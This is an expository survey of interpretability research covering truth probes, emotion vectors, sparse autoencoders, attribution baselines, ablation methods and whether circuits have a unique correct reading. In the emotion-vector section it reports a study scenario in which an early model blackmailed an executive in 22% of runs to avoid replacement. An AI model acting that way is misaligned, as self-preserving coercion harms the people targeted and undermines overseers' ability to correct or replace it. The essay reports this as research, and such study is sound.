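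So Gemma 3 27B has a readable signal for truth that doesn't necessarily flip when the model plays a character. This favors the role explanation, at least for single exchanges. But the training data resemble the opposite-day data, and it isn't clear why one probe flipped and the other didn't. The new probe reads the end of a full-sentence answer instead of a bare "Yes" or "No". Von Klinski and colleagues also didn't test long conversations, so an obvious next step would be to run their probe on the chakras conversation.

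Evidence that a value has changed should include how the model uses it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked at both probe scores and behavior when models played historical figures such as Darwin. They put probe scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Prompts and examples made the models speak in character but had little effect on how the probe scored the false beliefs of the period. The effects of further training on Llama 3.3 70B varied:

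| Training | Rise in score for false claims | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| A longer program of character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful advice that makes a model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% |

(The last score is for claims about historical atrocities, where the rise was largest.) So a probe's reading can shift along with a real change in what a model will defend, but here that took more than a prompt. Ghosh's probes did follow a prompted character's beliefs, but removing the directions they read hardly affected the answers. Neither experiment supports the view that a prompt alone changes a truth value the model relies on. The question remains open for the conversations about chakras and consciousness, because Lampinen and colleagues didn't ask Gemma to defend its new claims or reason from them.

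### Whether a context-free feature exists

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence against the view that factuality always depends on context. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, performed close to chance on answers that flatter the user and on statements by a model told to pretend to be dishonest. But a single probe trained on all of these cases did well on each of them, which Ying and colleagues take to show that a general truth direction exists.

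Joint training can also succeed when the network has no general truth feature. Suppose statements about cities lie at (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, while statements about ethics lie at (0, 1) when true and (0, −1) when false. A probe with the direction (1, 1) sorts both kinds perfectly, although the network has two separate features. Ying and colleagues also found that pushing activations along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, whereas pushing along directions specific to one domain improved them. The model may therefore make little use of a general feature, if it has one.

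Testing a probe in a new context is more informative, and the results are mixed. The probe from von Klinski and colleagues transferred from plain facts to characters it had never seen. In Jayabahu's game, however, a probe trained on both allies and rivals fell as low as 0.282 when the prompt didn't state the bit and the model had to work it out from a comparison. A newly trained probe reached 1.000 on the same task, so the information was still present, but the old direction no longer decoded it correctly.

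Researchers can also look for a change of meaning by training a new probe at each turn and comparing the directions. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) does this for agreement in discussions and reports that the directions become more alike as the discussion goes on. But two probes can differ even when the network hasn't changed. For one prompt in Jayabahu's experiments, a new probe and an older one were both perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the older one scored 0.986.

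In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) study truth directions without training probes. For each statement, they subtract the activation vector for a false completion from the one for a true completion, with and without background text, and measure the angle between the two differences. The angle was near 90° in early layers and smallest in the middle ones, and it was larger when the text contradicted what the model had learned. It measures how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, whether or not the model represents truth. They instruct the model to support the statement in one completion and refute it in the other, and the truth label determines only which vector they subtract. Relabeling a true statement as false would reverse both differences and leave the angle unchanged, so the angle doesn't by itself show that a truth direction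 turns with context.

Steering gives more direct evidence of a change in meaning. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, at the token before the answer, that predicted whether "Yes" was correct. With no earlier conversation, pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma answer "Yes" to chakra questions more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "Yes" less often. If the conversation had changed only the value along this direction, the push should have kept its effect, as it did for the consciousness questions. The factuality probe uses a different direction at a different token, so these results don't settle what happened to it.

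### Emotion vectors that follow the text

A direction can also keep its meaning but measure something shorter-lived than its name suggests. In the Anthropic study *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed directions that varied strongly in neutral text.

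The resulting vectors affect behavior. In one scenario, an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, and an early version of the model did so in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering towards "calm" made it rarer. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports similar vectors in a Gemma model, including one for "nervous" that makes words like "anxiety" more likely. This is some evidence that other models have emotion vectors, but it doesn't show how long they stay active.

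In Claude, emotion vectors track the emotion that is relevant at the current token. The "terrified" vector is more active when a user cheerfully writes that 8,000 mg of Tylenol has taken away all their pain than when the dose is 1,000 mg. Activation just before Claude's reply predicts the emotion in the reply (r = 0.87) better than activation at the end of the user's message does (r = 0.59). If a text says that a friend is calm, the "calm" vector becomes active again when the text later refers to her.

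Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for a lasting state. They generated dialogues that began by describing a speaker's emotion. The speaker then expressed it, hid it or talked about something else. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker had, using activations from the speaker's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
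|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

These figures suggest a state that persists while the speaker talks about other things, but the test dialogues came from the same five set-ups as the training dialogues. On ordinary documents, the classifier's directions were only weakly active, and the passages that activated them most had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned quirks of the dialogues. If Claude has a lasting emotional state, they think it is either represented non-linearly or implicit in what the attention mechanism can retrieve from earlier tokens.

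### Being calm and representing calm

An active "calm" vector at a token position is good evidence that calm is represented there. Saying that the model is calm goes further, because it attributes the state to the model and implies that the state lasts for a while. Chalmers's contrast between decoding *cat* and decoding *the cat sat on the mat* applies here, since decoding "calm" is not the same as decoding "the Assistant is calm".

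Sofroniew and colleagues studied dialogues in which two speakers had different emotions. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. Both sets worked in much the same way for the user, the Assistant and invented characters. The same "calm" vector can therefore be active while Claude processes a user's message and while it writes its own reply, so the vector alone doesn't identify who is calm.

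The vectors don't show how long an emotion lasts, either. In one exchange with an excited user, the "calm" vector was inactive during the user's message and active during Claude's reply. The vector tracks the emotion relevant to the current text, and the speaker had changed, so this doesn't show that the Assistant was agitated and then calmed down. A changing readout doesn't show that a stored value has changed, as with secret numbers that seem to drift during a guessing game.

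A character's mood can still affect a whole conversation without having a value at every token. A bank could keep only a list of transactions and add them up whenever a customer asks for the balance. Claude may likewise work out the Assistant's mood from earlier tokens when it matters. The mood would then be undefined in many of the activation vectors, because the network hasn't computed it there, even though the computational state as a whole contains the information. The steering results are compatible with this, since a representation can influence a decision without lasting beyond it.

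### What sparse autoencoders assume about time

Standard sparse autoencoders aren't designed to distinguish lasting states from passing ones. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show this by writing the sparsity penalty as an assumption about probabilities. The training loss adds up a penalty R(z_t) for the latent activations z_t at each token t. A sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities:

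P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λR(z_t)).

Probabilities multiply in this way when events are independent. Using the autoencoder therefore means assuming that the features at each token are unrelated to those before it, and that about as many features are active at the start of a text as at the end. But Lubana and colleagues found that the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in an activation vector, and that activations varied along more dimensions later in a text.

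Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new:

x_t ≈ D(z_(p,t) + z_(n,t)),

where D is the dictionary, z_(p,t) combines information from earlier tokens, and z_(n,t) is sparse. It reconstructs activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed at the start of the next, while ordinary autoencoders mostly grouped tokens by the words themselves. Some of this smoothness is built in, because a weighted average of earlier tokens tends to change slowly. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also separates high-level features from local ones, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns a separate timescale for each feature.

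Such tools could help find a lasting mood, if there is one, but a direction whose meaning changes is a different problem. Temporal Feature Analysis allows a feature's activity to depend on earlier tokens, but it uses the same dictionary D at every position. If a direction stood for "true" early in a conversation and for "what this character would say" later, the method would still treat it as one feature. Researchers would need to test the direction's effect at both points, as Lampinen and colleagues did when they steered Gemma before and after the chakras conversation.

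## Attribution scores and the value of an absent feature

Steering changes a feature and measures the effect on the output, whereas attribution starts from an output and divides it among the features that led to it. For example, a bank might want to know how much an applicant's income and debts each contributed to a credit score. An attribution method compares the model's output with what it would have been without each feature. But a model that takes income as an input can't run without a value for it, so the method has to put in some value, called the *baseline*, to stand for the feature's absence.

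### Dividing a product

The best-known way to divide an output comes from game theory. The *Shapley value* shares a group's earnings among its members by adding them one at a time, recording how much each adds on arrival, and averaging over every possible order. For a model with n features, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write the share of feature i as

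sᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that don't include i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. In the version they call Baseline Shapley, features in S keep their values from the input and all others take their values from the baseline.

The model f = x₁ × x₂ outputs 6 for the input (2, 3), and the two baselines in the table give different intermediate results.

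| Features present | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| x₁ only | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 × 3 = 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Both | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

With the baseline (0, 0), the first feature included adds nothing and the second adds 6, so each gets a share of 3. With (1, 1), x₁ adds 1 if it is included first and 3 if second, so its share is the average, 2. x₂ adds 2 or 4, so its share is 3. These shares add up to 5 rather than 6 because the model's output at the baseline is 1. The model and the input are the same in both cases, but the shares differ because the two baselines define "absent" differently.

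For any baseline (b₁, b₂), the share of x₁ works out as

s₁ = ½(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ + b₂).

With a baseline of (4, 0), x₁ gets −3 and x₂ gets 9, so the choice of baseline can change even the sign of a share. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, gives the same shares for this model, so its shares depend on the baseline too.

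The formula also gives x₁ a score of zero whenever x₁ equals its baseline. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that, with a baseline of zero, features that are 1 when something is present and 0 when it is absent never get credit for an absence. If a bank's model approves a loan because the applicant has never defaulted, the feature for past defaults still gets a score of zero.

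### Several ways to be absent

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies certain axioms, for example that a member who never adds anything gets nothing. But the axioms don't specify v(S), which researchers have defined in several ways. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) illustrates the differences with a model that recommends job applicants to a moving company. The model recommends every man and no women, and ignores whether they are good at lifting. In the data, 90% of applicants are men and all the good lifters are men. The table gives the scores for a man who is a good lifter.

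| Value used for an absent feature | Being male | Lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| Random value from the data | 0.10 | 0 |
| Each possible value equally often | 0.50 | 0 |
| Random value from applicants who match on the other features | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last method gives credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Once we know that an applicant lifts well, we know that he is a man, so his lifting predicts the recommendation. An auditor relying on these scores would conclude that the model considers both features equally. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a diabetes model that used only three of its ten features. Matching on the other features gave the seven unused ones nonzero scores.

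### Removing a feature inside a network

Researchers measure the importance of an internal feature or component by *ablation*, which means replacing its activation while the network runs. *Zero ablation* replaces the activation with zeros, *mean ablation* with its average over a set of reference texts, and *resample ablation* with its value on another text chosen at random. Choosing a method therefore means assuming which value represents the absence of the feature or component.

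Suppose a layer places the days of the week on a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, −3). After "The kettle has boiled", the layer's point is near the center because the text names no day. Zero ablation would move the point to (0, 0), which is three times as far from the center as any day and closest in direction to Wednesday. Resample ablation would move it to a particular day, if every reference text names one. Mean ablation would hardly move it, if the seven days are equally common in those texts.

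Mean ablation works well here only because the average of all the days happens to coincide with "no day". If a network stores a running total between 0 and 20 along a line, the average might be 10, which is itself a valid total, so mean ablation would insert a total into a text that has no sum in it. When a feature is undefined, there is no value to remove. Any effect on the output comes from the inserted value or from erasing the network's representation that there was no value.

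Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two kinds of effect *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put it in a state unlike any it encountered in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage on a given task:

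a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the model's normal output for a random input X, M(X, a) is its output with the constant a in place of the activation, and L measures the difference.

Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on sentences that mention two people and break off just before the name of the one who receives something. If Mary and John go shopping and Mary gives away an apple, for example, the missing name is "John". For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11% of that of zero ablation, 18% of that of resample ablation and 33% of that of mean ablation. None of the replacements carries any information about the input, so they attribute the larger effects of the other three methods to spoofing. That seems right, but the best constant isn't necessarily neutral. The missing word in this task is always a name, so the constant could help by encoding "a name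 comes next".

The choice of ablation method can also affect which parts of a network researchers consider important. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that, on the same task, a published circuit accounted for less of the model's behavior under resample ablation than under mean ablation. The circuit's discoverers might have found a different circuit with another method. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that with zero ablation, the circuit needed more components to maintain the model's performance.

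### States the network never reaches

Combining parts of two ordinary states can produce an unusual one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the center.

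This may be harmless, because later layers may be insensitive to the direction in which the state has moved. But suppose a later unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). Inside the disc, h₁ + h₂ is at most about 1.41, so the unit outputs 0 on every natural input. At (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. If this unit affects the answer, the experiment has measured a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues found unnatural states after three common kinds of intervention, although they note that this alone doesn't make the conclusions wrong.

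In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to check whether an intervention depended on them. When they ran distributed alignment search on these models for a task of choosing between "he" and "she", 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, except where each affected neuron stayed within its natural range. Measuring how far the altered state was from natural ones didn't expose the problem, because interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the other successes.

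In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when the search excluded the directions that normally carry the information. Hidden pathways therefore seem to be rare in ordinary experiments, though this check can miss pathways made of units that each stay within their usual range.

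### An impossibility theorem

A distant baseline can also make attribution useless for questions about small changes. Take a model with one input x, currently 2, and a baseline of 0. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. With only one feature, its score must then be f(2) − f(0). Compare two models:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 3x up to x = 1, and 4 − x above that

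f and g both output 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, so the score is 2 for each. But raising x slightly above 2 increases f and decreases g, so we can't predict the direction of the change from the score.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for methods that are complete and *linear*, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods. A method is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The theorem also requires that the baseline lie outside the small region around the input that the question is about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to include pairs like f and g. Neural networks easily meet the second of these conditions.

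In the worst case, any test that uses only the scores to decide whether the output rises with x does no better than guessing. If it returns "rises" with probability at least p for every rising model, it also returns "rises" with probability at least p for some falling model.

The theorem doesn't apply to a class that contains only linear models, whose slope is the same everywhere. It also doesn't rule out using the gradient at the input, which directly measures the effect of small changes, or running the model at 2 and at 2.1. It doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like g. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate result: no ranking of correlated features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

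### Attribution graphs

Shapley values usually divide an output among the inputs. An *attribution graph* also traces the steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one for a single prompt as follows:

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*, which imitates the model's MLP layers using features that are mostly inactive, like those of a sparse autoencoder.
2. Run the prompt. Hold the attention patterns fixed and add whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce as "error nodes", so that the output matches the original model's exactly.
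3. Connect each active feature s to each later feature t that it affects, with the strength A = a_s · w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight from s to t.
4. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output.

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths. One goes from "plays" and "sport" to features for naming a sport, and the other goes from "Michael Jordan" to features for basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other path, as the graph predicted.

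The baseline here is zero for every feature. The strength a_s · w is how much t's input would fall if s's activation were zero. An inactive feature therefore has no effect in the graph, just as the absence of a past default gets no attribution in the loan model, and this can hide the reason for an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that features for well-known people suppress. The model answers the question about Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but a standard graph leaves them out. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", for whom they are on. This in effect replaces the zero baseline with another prompt.

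The graphs describe a substitute for the model, so researchers have to test them on the original. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the model. When the researchers disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged further with each layer. In many of the tests, the researchers multiplied an activation by −1 instead of setting it to zero, although these features are never negative in normal use. The graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

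### Tracing a probe's score

An attribution graph normally explains why a model produced a certain token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) uses the same technique, under the name *concept-targeted attribution*, to explain a probe's score, S = θ·x, where θ is the probe's direction and x is the activation vector. This can be useful when a model represents something that its output doesn't express. For example, a model might process a toxic quotation in a report and continue with the harmless word "removed".

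For each prompt, the researchers made one graph for the probe and one for the next token, then removed the features that appeared in only one of them. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the graph for a toxicity probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing the features found only in the token graph changed the most likely next token every time but changed the probe's score by less than 1.

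The drop in the score is partly guaranteed, because the method selects features that contribute to the score. The unchanged token is more informative, although the model might still use the toxicity features later in its reply. The score has no natural zero, and here too there is no baseline from ordinary text, so we can't tell whether 41.3 still counts as toxic.

The results for truth were weaker. Removing the probe's features in Gemma lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed a quarter of the next tokens, but doing the same in Llama-3.2-1B had almost no effect on the score. One of the main features behind Gemma's truth score responds to the names of cities and countries. Palit and colleagues class it as a falsehood detector because it is sensitive to mismatched places, as in "The capital of France is Berlin". But true statements about capitals also contain such names. So the graph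 can explain the score correctly and still give us reason to doubt that the score measures truth.

### Attribution as a contrastive question

Merrick and Taly defend attribution by treating it as an explanation of why the model gave this output rather than its output for some reference input. The shares of 3 and 3 explain why the product is 6 rather than 0, and the shares of 2 and 3 explain why it is 6 rather than 1, so the two sets don't conflict.

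This also makes some averages easier to interpret. Being male scored 0.10 in the first row of the hiring table because the method compared the applicant with the whole pool. His sex scores 0 when he is compared with another man, because it makes no difference, and 1 when he is compared with a woman, because it accounts for the entire recommendation. Since 10% of the pool are women, the average is 0.10. Someone investigating discrimination should ask for the comparison with women. The defense doesn't extend to the third row, because matching on the other features can't be broken down into comparisons of this kind, as Merrick and Taly show.

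I think the defense succeeds against the charge that the scores are arbitrary, provided that people report the baseline. But a stated baseline doesn't determine how to divide the difference between the features. Setting either x₁ or x₂ alone to 0 lowers the product from 6 to 0, so neither change lowers it by 3, the score that an equal split gives each feature. The equal split comes from averaging over the orders in which the features can be added, which is a reasonable convention but isn't specified by the question.

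The comparison can also involve impossible cases even when both the input and the reference are ordinary. To compare a 50-year-old who has worked for 30 years with a 20-year-old who has never worked, Baseline Shapley uses the model's output for a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years. Mixing values this way inside a network can produce the unnatural states that Grant and colleagues describe.

A contrast between two values also requires the feature to have a value. If a text says that a meeting is on Monday, we can replace Monday with Tuesday and measure what difference the change makes. If we insert Tuesday into the text about the kettle, we get an equally definite number, but it measures the effect of adding a day. The original text doesn't mention a day, so the number can't be the day's contribution to it.

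## Whether there is one correct reading of a network's state

Two attribution scores can differ because they compare the input with different baselines, and both can be right. Other disagreements are harder to resolve. Suppose one researcher finds that a network adds x and y first, another finds that it adds y and z first, and both claims pass the same tests. One claim may be wrong, and a better test could show which. Or the network's state may fit both descriptions equally well, in which case neither is the only correct one.

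### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search rotates an activation vector before swapping parts of it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* replaces the rotation with an alignment map φ, which can be any reversible relabeling of activation vectors. It proves that if nothing else limits φ, some φ makes the swaps match any algorithm for the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

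1. The possible inputs form a list, as texts do.
2. Different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the activation vector determines the input, so φ can store the value of the algorithm's variable in one part of the relabeled vector whether or not the network computed that value. After a swap, φ has to turn the mixed result back into an activation vector. The third assumption guarantees that some activation vector produces the output the algorithm predicts.

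For example, suppose an algorithm computes y + z before adding x. If we replace that sum for the input (1, 2, 3) with the sum from (4, 5, 6), the output should be 1 + 11 = 12. φ passes the test if it maps the mixed code to any vector that makes the network output 12. It works like a lookup table, so we learn little from a pass about how the network adds.

Flexible maps also succeeded in experiments where the fifth assumption failed because the network couldn't do the task. One task was to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matching or both mismatched. With the most flexible maps, over 80% of swaps worked in a small network with random weights. In trained networks, rotations had mostly failed at the third layer, which suggested that the variables were hard to find there, but with flexible maps they could be found at every layer.

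The second task was to name the person who receives something, and the algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia language models of every size tested. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start of training.

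These maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new material can therefore reveal that a map has memorized its examples.

Another remedy is to allow only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, even these can create parasite features like the misleading carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B. They imagine a copy of a language model with one extra neuron that registers the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. But a map that mixes this neuron with a direction for verb number can make it look as though the model gives feminine subjects plural verbs.

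### A feature that linear readouts miss

Restricting readouts can also miss information that a layer contains, as a technical AI safety puzzle from 2026 illustrates. In the puzzle, a small classifier detects eight properties of a short text, including whether it mentions food and whether it mentions a country. At one hidden layer, linear probes recovered seven of the properties almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.995. For countries, the linear probe scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while a probe with its own hidden layer scored 0.99.

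The classifier stores both properties along one direction. The sign of an activation vector's position on this line indicates food, and its distance from zero indicates a country. In simplified form, the positions are:

| | Country | No country |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 3 |
| No food | −1 | −3 |

A linear readout can only set a threshold on the line, and no single threshold separates 1 and −1 from 3 and −3. Squaring the positions gives 1 and 9, which a threshold can separate. In the real classifier, the squared position on the food direction predicted countries with an AUROC of 0.976. Food and countries were unrelated in the data, so a correlation between them doesn't explain this result.

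The classifier's later layers use this layer's activations to detect countries with over 95% accuracy, yet someone who accepted only linear readouts would conclude that the layer has no value for "mentions a country". Researchers can also produce such encodings deliberately through training. A similar classifier, trained to prevent a linear probe from detecting countries, put the texts that mention them in two clusters on either side of the rest. The linear AUROC was 0.52 and the non-linear AUROC was 0.97.

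One compromise is to allow any readout that the network's later layers could perform. This rule would permit squaring in the puzzle. But the later layers of a language model can also add two numbers, so the rule would also permit a readout that returns a sum the model hasn't computed yet.

### Counting rival explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that pass standard tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An explanation consists of a circuit, which is the part of the network that performs the computation, and an interpretation, which assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in the circuit.

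A simpler network shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ = 2x + y and h₂ = x + 2y, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal.

| Input (x, y) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

To read a neuron as a logic gate, we choose a threshold and count anything above it as true. With a threshold of 0.5, h₁ and h₂ are both OR gates, and with 2.5 they are both AND gates. So we can read the network as computing "OR but not AND", with h₁ as the OR gate and h₂ as the AND gate, or the other way around. If both thresholds are 1.5, h₁ is x and h₂ is y. All three descriptions are correct at every step for all four inputs.

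Interchange interventions rule out all three descriptions. If we insert h₁ from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1), both neurons are 2 and the output becomes 0. Under the first two descriptions, neither gate changes value, so the output should still be 1. The third description fails when we insert h₁ from (1, 1) into (0, 1). Under it, the output should be 0, but the neurons are 3 and 2, so the network outputs 1.

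However, stricter tests don't always eliminate rival readings. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons in which every swap had the predicted effect. Both algorithms passed, and between them they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways.

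As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements that passed the swap test rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of competing interpretations, but the effect leveled off after four gates.

Nobody can search a language model this thoroughly, but researchers can look for alternative circuits one at a time. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) penalized their search for reusing connections it had already selected. They found two circuits in GPT-2 for naming the recipient, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289. The circuits shared only 96 connections, yet each solved the task perfectly with all other connections switched off. Chen and colleagues conclude that such a circuit is one valid mechanism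 among many.

The evidence that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits is weaker. Removing only the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, even though over 90% of the second circuit was still in place. Unless the 96 connections the circuits share are crucial, the second circuit seems to work only when much of the model is switched off.

Smaller groups of neurons can also substitute for one another. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose first step gives Simba and whose second gives Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question about the first step often made a model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with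 no neurons in common could each change it too.

This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a weak preference for the right answer, but in 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the results. A model that is nearly undecided needs only a small push, which many groups of neurons can supply. So finding two sufficient groups doesn't mean that the model stores "Simba" twice.

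### Realism about features

A realist holds that the network determines which reading is correct, whether or not anyone can find out. The argument might go like this:

1. Later layers respond to some differences between activation vectors and ignore others.
2. Which differences they respond to doesn't depend on how anyone describes the network.
3. A reading is correct if it marks the differences that later layers respond to.
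4. So the network determines the correct reading.

This deals well with the extra gender neuron. A probe could read the subject's gender from it perfectly, but no later layer responds to it, so it isn't a feature the model uses.

But several readings can meet the third condition, as they did in Méloux and colleagues' networks. These rival readings may be descriptions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a token that appeared earlier in the text. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but circuits found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and swaps between the rare and common cases succeeded. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

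The search had apparently chosen among interchangeable connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same methods detected a difference there. The methods' failure to find one in Pythia is therefore some evidence that there was none.

This response doesn't help when rival algorithms have different intermediate variables. If one algorithm includes "x or y" and another doesn't, whether the network has a value for "x or y" depends on which algorithm we choose. A realist could say the list of candidates is wrong. The network with h₁ and h₂ compares two weighted sums and contains no logic gates. That description holds under every swap, but it does so because it is the network's own arithmetic. For a language model, the equivalent description would have billions of terms, and any shorter one would leave something out.

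Researchers partly choose which details to leave out. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are similar across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit can also reproduce a model's behavior accurately while combining two distinct mechanisms.

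### Content from causal role

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a part of a network can get its content from its role in a computation:

1. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, perhaps after a relabeling of its activations.
2. A part of the network represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for the task, and the part could get the property wrong.
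3. A part that plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables can meet these conditions, and it then has that variable's content.

Suppose a network has to determine whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. One part of it plays the role of the variable "the faces have the same expression". If experimenters set this part to "different" while both faces are smiling, the part misrepresents the faces and the network gives the wrong answer.

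But if every network implements every algorithm, this view assigns far too many contents. Hilary Putnam made a similar objection in 1988, when he argued that a loose enough definition of implementation lets an ordinary physical object count as running any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements all these algorithms if we allow any relabeling, but they deny that every such claim is explanatory. A good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs. If the network compares expressions by a general method, it should still work when arrows replace the faces, whereas a lookup table made from faces gives no reason to expect that.

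This is a reasonable way to choose between explanations, but it makes the choice depend on what we want to predict. Two readings might do equally well on arrows but differ on sounds. Geiger and colleagues accept this too, since they think good explanations suit the goals of the people who use them.

Geiger and colleagues also raise a difficulty about errors. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two faces have the same expression, except for one pair that it wrongly treats as matching. If we interpret the network using a variable that means "the same expression", it misrepresents that pair. But an algorithm with a variable that means "the same expression, or this particular pair" fits the network perfectly, and on that reading nothing is misrepresented. To call the answer an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. They suggest that simpler algorithms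 may also predict better, which would justify the preference but would not show that the network itself determines it.

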